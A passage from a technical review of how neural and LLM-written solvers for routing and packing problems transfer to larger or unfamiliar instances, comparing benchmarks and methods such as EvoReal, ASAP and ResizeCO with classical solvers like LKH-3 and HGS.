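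Neural solvers look worst on large CVRP instances. The nearest-neighbour rule has a gap of 11.8% on the six library instances with more than 10,000 customers. Among the networks that build a solution once without improving it, only L2R (11.1%) and SIL (10.8%) solved all six with a smaller gap. BQ had a gap of 41.5% on the five it solved. SIL did poorly on small instances, solving 65 of the 99 with fewer than 1,000 customers, with an average gap of 40%. SIL has separate networks for different sizes, and the weights Ba and colleagues selected probably came from large instances and transferred badly to small ones.

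For each solver, Ba and colleagues tried all the released weights and reported those that solved the most library instances. This favours the networks a little, because the test instances influenced the choice. But they also disadvantaged the networks by ruling out beam search and repeated attempts on rotated or mirrored maps, which many developers rely on.

No single network is best on every instance. *Neural Solver Selection for Combinatorial Optimization* trains a model to choose the most suitable of several neural solvers for each instance. Compared with the best single solver, choosing this way reduced the optimality gap by 0.88% on TSPLib and 0.71% on CVRPLib with little extra time. Developers can also generate training instances that resemble these libraries, or fine-tune on the libraries, but the results are no longer zero-shot.

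### ML4CO-Bench-101 and its friendlier result

*ML4CO-Bench-101* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares neural solvers on 65 test sets for seven problems. Ma and colleagues argue that heuristics applied before or after the network should not compensate for a weak network, so their first experiment uses the simplest greedy decoding and no post-processing. The second adds decoding and improvement procedures and compares the best neural solvers with classical ones.

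The *ML4CO-Bench-101* code page reports that neural methods outperformed classical solvers on some test sets and that most were faster. The instances are very different from those in FrontierCO, whose result appears to be the opposite. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ML4CO-Bench-101* page republishes 35,578 of the project's solutions with a reference value for each. Judging by how the instances are numbered, more than half are routing problems with only 50 or 100 nodes. These are close to the sizes on which developers usually train, and classical solvers handle them almost perfectly. In the sample shown, the neural solution to a 100-city TSP matches the reference to three decimals, and three CVRP solutions are 1.2% to 2.0% worse than their references.

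In one sampled win, on maximum cut, the network cut 8,930 edges of a large preferential-attachment graph, 2.2% more than the reference solution's 8,734. The reference was therefore not optimal. How useful such a win is depends on which solver supplied the reference and whether it had as much time as the network.

The claim about speed needs similar care because neural solvers process many instances at once on a GPU, while classical ones usually run on a single CPU core. Luo and colleagues warn that their own running times are not directly comparable for this reason. The comparison can also mislead on small instances, where LKH-3 may find the best tour early and keep searching without improving it.

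The results of the two benchmarks are therefore compatible. Networks do well on small instances from familiar generators, sometimes beating a classical reference, but they usually lose to classical solvers on large library instances when both have the same time limit.

### Programs written by language models

A language model can also write a solver rather than solve instances itself. An agent reads the problem description, writes a program, runs it on examples and revises it. The finished program runs without a neural network, so the question is whether the code handles instances that the agent didn't see.

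FrontierCO included agents such as FunSearch and ReEvo, which keep and modify the best programs found so far. They beat the classical reference on some instance sets, but their results varied widely on others. Feng and colleagues found that the agents rarely discovered new algorithms. Most of the gains came from choosing and configuring known ones, such as simulated annealing and large neighbourhood search, which repeatedly destroys and repairs part of a solution. This may help with transfer, since these algorithms are not trained on any instance family, but it also means that an agent's success partly reflects the quality of published algorithms.

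*FrontierOR* (2026) tests more recent models on a harder task, which is to write an efficient algorithm for each of 180 problems from the operations research literature, given a plain-language description. The programs usually ran, but as instances grew they increasingly violated constraints or returned poor solutions. The most common failures were misspecified constraints and incorrectly formatted output.

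Wang, Hajek and colleagues (2026) report in *The FrontierOR Challenge* that the strongest model in the latest evaluation, Claude Fable 5, came within 1% of Gurobi's result or beat it, in no more time, on 39% of the large instances. Gurobi is a demanding but imperfect reference, because it fails to prove optimality within an hour on 46% of these instances. The models' programs could also call Gurobi, so some of the successes may owe more to a good formulation than to a new algorithm. Each model wrote one program per problem and could only fix errors that stopped the program from running, so an agent that measures its solutions and keeps improving the code might do better.

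Wang and colleagues are organising a competition in which teams will submit agent-written programs from January 2027. The programs must solve hidden instances on two processor cores, using only open-source software. The final, in February, will use problems from outside the published benchmark.

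## Methods for widening transfer and what their tests show

Developers can improve a network's zero-shot results on unfamiliar instances by changing its training data, its architecture or the rule that turns its scores into decisions. They can also continue training it on the target family, which requires instances from that family or a program that generates them. Many papers combine several of these changes, so working out which one produced the improvement takes some care.

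### Wider training data

The simplest change is to train on several instance families at once, as MILP-Evolve did with more than a thousand classes of integer program. *ASP* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) instead chooses the families during training, using a method from game theory to expose the solver to unfamiliar distributions and a curriculum that changes the instance size.

Meta-learning also trains on several families, but it looks for weights that adapt quickly to a new one. Sahil Manchanda and colleagues applied it to neural solvers in 2022, and Jianan Zhou and colleagues extended it in 2023 to families that differ in both size and layout. In the standard version, called MAML, the weights $\theta$ take a trial step on each family $i$, and training then improves the results after those steps:

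$$\theta_i'=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_i(\theta),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\beta\nabla_\theta\sum_i L_i(\theta_i').$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss on family $i$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes. The objective rewards good performance after a little further training, so there is no strong reason to expect large zero-shot gains.

Fang, Weng and Ban (2025), in *ASAP*, added the meta-learning method MAML to POMO and tested it on TSPLib. On maps with more than 1,000 cities, MAML reduced the zero-shot gap from 60.1% to 53.2%. Further training worsened ordinary POMO's gap to 71.2% but improved the meta-learned version's to 49.3%. Both remained far worse than the nearest-neighbour rule, whose gap is about 25%. On clustered maps of 1,000 cities, MAML didn't improve the zero-shot gap, which was 57.3% without it and 58.1% with it. The study had no control network trained on the same mixture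 of families without MAML's trial steps, so some of the TSPLib gain may come from the wider data.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, applied adversarial training to problems with several objectives. In their two-objective TSP, each city has a position on each of two maps, the tour should be short on both, and the user states how much each map matters. The attack moves the cities of uniform instances in three small steps, each in the direction that makes the solver do worse. The solver then continues training on a balanced mixture of these instances and new uniform ones. Training also concentrates on user preferences that the solver handles badly.

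Liu and colleagues tested the solvers on clustered instances, which neither version had trained on. They scored the solvers by hypervolume, which measures how much of the range of possible trade-offs the solutions cover. With 100 cities, one solver's shortfall against a method based on LKH fell from 1.40% to 0.06%. With 200 cities, it fell only from 2.07% to 1.47%, so most of the shortfall remained when the size changed too. The comparison solvers did not receive the same amount of extra training, which may explain part of the improvement.

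### Generators that imitate real maps

*Bridging Synthetic and Real Routing Problems via LLM-Guided Instance Generation* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues) presents EvoReal, which uses real instances to decide what to generate. The language model o3 writes programs that generate maps. To score a program, EvoReal briefly trains an existing solver on the program's maps and measures the solver's gap on real library instances. It keeps the best programs, which o3 combines and modifies. The solver then trains for longer on 100-node instances from the best programs, and finally on library instances.

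The table gives average gaps before and after this process. The last two columns cover only the largest instances, which have 1,000 to 5,000 cities in TSPLib and at least 500 nodes in CVRPLib's Set X.

| Solver and library | Before | After | Largest, before | Largest, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMO, TSPLib | 26.66% | 11.59% | 64.84% | 32.43% |
| LEHD greedy, TSPLib | 5.26% | 2.94% | 11.27% | 5.37% |
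| LEHD with 50 rebuilds, TSPLib | 2.48% | 1.05% | 6.47% | 2.54% |
| POMO, Set X | 21.53% | 4.87% | 41.15% | 6.20% |
| LEHD greedy, Set X | 12.52% | 4.68% | 17.74% | 4.22% |
| LEHD with 50 rebuilds, Set X | 5.90% | 2.71% | 8.27% | 3.00% |

These results are not zero-shot, because Zhu and colleagues used 48 of the 70 TSPLib test instances and 70 of the 100 Set X instances to choose the generators and to train the solvers in the final stage. They report that the solvers also do well on the remaining instances, but the averages above include both groups.

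An ablation, which removes one part of a method to see how much it contributes, gives cleaner evidence. The real training instances had at most 500 cities, and the generated ones had only 100. On TSPLib maps with 1,000 to 5,000 cities, LEHD's greedy gap fell from 11.27% to 8.7% after training on real instances alone, to 6.08% after training on generated ones alone, and to 5.37% after training on both. The network therefore learned something about layout from the generated maps that carried over to maps at least ten times larger. However, large library instances had influenced which generators were kept.

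The language model's contribution was moderate. In a separate ablation on one type of generator, the solver's gap was 22.2% before further training, 19.8% after training with a simple hand-written generator, and 16.5% on average after training with the five best evolved ones. The hand-written generator therefore achieved just over 40% of the improvement seen with the evolved ones.

### Keeping decisions local

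A single scaling factor cannot suit a map that has both dense clusters and empty regions, so some solvers rescale each neighbourhood separately. INViT gives the network the unvisited cities nearest to the current one and rescales their coordinates to a standard range, which makes crowded and sparse areas look similar. Because the network receives only nearby cities, it can overlook a distant one that it should visit next.

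Fang and colleagues compared a small version of INViT with POMO on TSPLib after training both on uniform 100-city maps. These are the zero-shot gaps:

| Cities | POMO | INViT |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | 1.92% | 2.65% |
| 100–1,000 | 13.49% | 6.22% |
| Over 1,000 | 60.05% | 10.33% |

INViT is slightly worse at the training size and far better beyond it. Ba and colleagues classify another design, ELG, as an ensemble of a local and a global policy, and the global one resembles POMO. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, ELG also transferred better than POMO, with a gap of 11.4% on the largest TSPLib group against POMO's 64.8%. Locality helped POMO-style solvers more in these tests than any change to the training data did, and it required no target instances. Larger decoders also improved transfer in the routing experiments, but they needed more computation.

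Davidovitch and colleagues looked for the same effect in the attention of a plain transformer and a graph transformer, both trained on 100-city maps. At 100 cities, both networks gave more attention to nearby cities than to distant ones. At 1,000 cities, only the graph transformer still did.

Their graph transformer runs a small GNN inside every encoder layer. The GNN passes messages between each city and its nearest neighbours, giving more weight to closer ones, and its output determines which cities that city attends to. It uses the 20 nearest neighbours on maps of up to 200 cities and the nearest tenth of the cities on larger maps. This resembles the percentage rule that transferred best in experiments by Joshi and colleagues.

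The attention measurements show that a preference survived, but not how much tour quality depends on it. Davidovitch and colleagues' own ablation of the encoder includes further training at the larger size, so it isn't a zero-shot test. Their results for other groups' solvers help to fill this gap. MaskCO uses a plain transformer, while DIFUSCO passes messages between near neighbours. Trained on 100 uniform cities and tested with frozen weights, they had these gaps:

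| Solver | 500 cities | 1,000 cities | 10,000 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaskCO | 3.99% | 8.10% | 362% |
| DIFUSCO | 3.27% | 4.19% | 6.75% |

MaskCO's developers released no settings for 10,000 cities, so Davidovitch and colleagues extended the settings for 1,000. Poor settings can't explain the 362% gap, because a MaskCO network trained on 1,000 cities had a gap of only 5.26% with the same settings. But DIFUSCO took about 13 times as long as MaskCO at 10,000 cities, and the two solvers differ in other ways, so locality may not account for the whole difference.

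### Proposing several actions before choosing one

A network that fails to rank the best next step first may still rank it among its top few. Fang and colleagues argue that identifying a set of promising actions therefore transfers better than identifying the single best one. Their method, ASAP, uses one network to propose a small set of actions, such as eight possible next cities, and another to choose among them. When the instance family changes, they freeze the proposing network and continue training only the choosing one.

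Their first theorem concerns one network used for both steps. Suppose it gives probability $p$ to the best of $n$ actions. The solver draws $k$ different actions according to the network's probabilities, then draws one of those $k$ in proportion to the same probabilities. Fang and colleagues estimate that the final choice is the best action with probability at least

$$\big(1-(1-p)^k\big)\cdot\frac{p}{p+\frac{k-1}{n-1}(1-p)}.$$

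The first factor is the chance that the best action is proposed, and the second is the chance that it is then chosen. They conclude that two steps beat one whenever $p>1/(n-1)$, a threshold barely better than guessing.

The proof fails at the second factor, which assigns average probability to the other proposed actions. Actions that the network favours are more likely to be proposed, so the best action usually competes with actions of above-average probability. Suppose there are 101 actions, and the network gives 0.90 to a wrong one, 0.02 to the best one and equal shares of the rest to the others. With $k=2$, the formula gives a success rate of 2.7%. The best action enters the pair about 20% of the time, but it then usually competes with an action 45 times as probable. The actual success rate is 0.7%, against 2% for a single draw. This case matters for transfer because a network may be confidently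 wrong on an unfamiliar family.

The theorem is also irrelevant to greedy decoding with a single network. If the solver always takes the most probable action, first narrowing the list to the top $k$ actions does not change its choice. Any gain must come from training a second network to choose differently.

In a second theorem, Fang and colleagues show that, for large enough $k$, a drop in $p$ hurts the proposal step less than the choice. For $n=50$ and a drop from 0.5 to 0.3, they give a threshold of about $k=5$, but their formula gives 6.6. Their main packing experiments use $k=3$. At that value, their formulas predict a loss of 22 percentage points for the proposal step and 5 for the choice, so the theory doesn't establish the claim.

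Fang and colleagues studied a packing problem in which boxes arrive one at a time and the solver must place each before seeing the next. For each possible placement, a search simulated many random sequences of later boxes and counted how often that placement led to the fullest container. Even on unfamiliar box sizes, the network's top three placements included the one the search ranked best more than 65% of the time. Restricting the search to placements the network proposed reduced the filled share of the container by at most 0.3 percentage points. On one set of small, unfamiliar boxes, the network alone filled 79.5% of the container, the restricted search 84.5% and the full search 84.8%. The network therefore proposed good placements but often failed to choose them.

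The search uses the same trained network to simulate the rest of the packing, so it may favour placements that the network knows how to follow up. Fang and colleagues also didn't run this experiment on routing. Their routing evidence comes from solution quality, such as these gaps on TSPLib maps with more than 1,000 cities:

| Solver | Zero-shot | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| POMO | 60.05% | 71.22% |
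| POMO with ASAP | 51.25% | 44.53% |
| INViT | 10.33% | 9.77% |
| INViT with ASAP | 8.36% | 7.41% |

ASAP improved both solvers before and after adaptation. Some of its zero-shot gain could come from having a second network, since the tests did not include a single network of the same total size. Freezing the proposing network during adaptation usually gave smaller gaps than training both networks, which is reasonable evidence that its proposals carry over to new families. A related method for independent set splits the work similarly, but uses an exact algorithm instead of a second network to complete the first network's decisions.

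### Training further at the target size

ResizeCO is the method by Davidovitch and colleagues that continues training a small-instance diffusion model at the target size. Each round of this further training has four steps:

1. The network scores every possible edge of a new instance.
2. A decoder builds a group of between 8 and 64 routes from different starting cities. At each city, it draws the next stop from the unvisited cities in proportion to their edge scores.
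3. A short run of 2-opt improves each route. Its length becomes the training signal.
4. The weights move as in ordinary reinforcement learning, with the group's average length as the baseline.

With $G$ routes over $N$ nodes, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{NG}\sum_{g=1}^{G}A_g\log p_\theta(\text{route}_g)+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

$A_g$ measures, in standard deviations, how much better route $g$ is than the group's average. The last term discourages the edge scores from drifting far from the original model's. Davidovitch and colleagues set $\beta=0$ when training for 10,000 nodes.

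Training depends on the decoder and on how long 2-opt runs. If 2-opt runs for too long, the routes in a group converge to the same solution, and the network can't learn from their lengths. The network also did not improve when it was trained with the usual greedy heatmap decoder instead of the city-by-city one, even with correct probabilities for the greedy decoder's choices.

At test time, ResizeCO scores the edges once, builds a route and improves it with beam $k$-opt, a local search whose moves each replace $k$ edges of the route. LKH explores such moves one chain at a time, which suits a CPU. For the TSP, ResizeCO extends up to 131,072 partial moves in parallel on a GPU, each replacing up to five edges, and applies many non-overlapping moves together.

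The table shows results for models that first trained on 100-node instances. The classical solver is the fastest setting of LKH-3 for the TSP and a short run of HGS for the CVRP. Each time is for a whole test set, which has 16 instances for the 10,000-city TSP and 64 or 128 otherwise.

| Target | ResizeCO gap | Time | Classical gap | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSP, 500 | 0.33% | 2.6 s | 0.12% | 8.6 s |
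| TSP, 1,000 | 0.81% | 7.5 s | 0.14% | 23 s |
| TSP, 10,000 | 4.03% | 43 s | 0.09% | 5.6 min |
| CVRP, 500 | 3.18% | 14 s | 2.96% | 52 s |
| CVRP, 1,000 | 3.43% | 16 s | 2.44% | 2.4 min |
| CVRP, 10,000 | −0.06% | 50 min | 0.85% | 2.2 h |

ResizeCO is faster in every comparison, but it runs on a GPU while the classical solvers use one CPU core. The instances are independent, so running the classical solvers on eight cores could cut their times to about an eighth. LKH-3 would then take about 42 seconds on the 10,000-city maps, with the same 0.09% gap.

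The negative gap on the largest CVRP instances means ResizeCO's routes were shorter than those from four-hour runs of HGS. Ba and colleagues found in their library tests that HGS is a weak reference at this size. On CVRPLib instances with 7,000 to 15,000 customers, ResizeCO's gap was 8.64%.

Davidovitch and colleagues also removed one component at a time. The columns show the sizes used for initial training and for testing on the TSP:

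| Version | 100 to 500 | 500 to 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 0.33% | 0.21% | 0.81% |
| No training at the target size | 2.71% | 0.77% | 3.23% |
| No initial training on small instances | 2.29% | 2.75% | 2.67% |
| Plain transformer | 0.52% | 0.27% | 2.42% |
| No beam $k$-opt | 0.46% | 0.28% | 1.29% |

The second row gives the zero-shot result, which uses the graph transformer and the new local search with frozen weights. When the problem grows from 100 to 1,000 cities, further training reduces the gap by 2.4 percentage points. The architecture matters much more for this tenfold increase than for the smaller ones, and reinforcement learning at the target size doesn't fully make up for leaving it out. The new search contributes about half a percentage point. These effects overlap, so they can't be added.

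Training one set of weights on a mix of all the target sizes gave TSP gaps of 0.36%, 0.97% and 4.27%, only slightly worse than training separate weights for each size. The starting size mattered more. A model first trained on solved 1,000-city instances had a gap of 2.05% at 10,000 cities, about half that of the model that started from 100 cities.

Other methods adapt the solver during use. Camerota Verdù, Castelli and Bortolussi, in *Scaling Combinatorial Optimization Neural Improvement Heuristics with Online Search and Adaptation*, add a beam search to a pre-trained network that improves existing tours, and report better results on larger TSP instances.

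### What each method needs

| Method | Target instances | Solved examples | Extra computation | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-learning | Only for adaptation | None with reinforcement learning | A trial step for each training family | No |
| Adversarial training | None | None with reinforcement learning | Making hard instances and training on them | No |
| Local design | None | Same as the original solver | Small | No |
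| ASAP | Only for adaptation | None | A second network | No |
| EvoReal | Yes, with best known costs | Small instances for LEHD, none for POMO | A short training run for every candidate generator | Optional |
| ResizeCO | Many, without solutions | About 1.3 million small instances for the TSP | Up to 200,000 training steps for each target size | In training and testing |

Target instances are quick and easy to obtain when a program can generate them. ResizeCO trained on 6,400 generated maps, each with 10,000 uniformly distributed cities. Real maps are much scarcer, and training at the right size does not prepare a solver for their layouts. With the best of four routes, ResizeCO's gap was 1.26% on TSPLib maps of 400 to 657 cities, against 0.21% on uniform 500-city maps. The gaps were 1.46% and 0.60% at around 1,000 cities, and 5.40% and 1.90% at around 12,000. ResizeCO's training needs no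 solved maps, so a generator evolved by EvoReal could supply it with large realistic ones, but neither group tested this combination.
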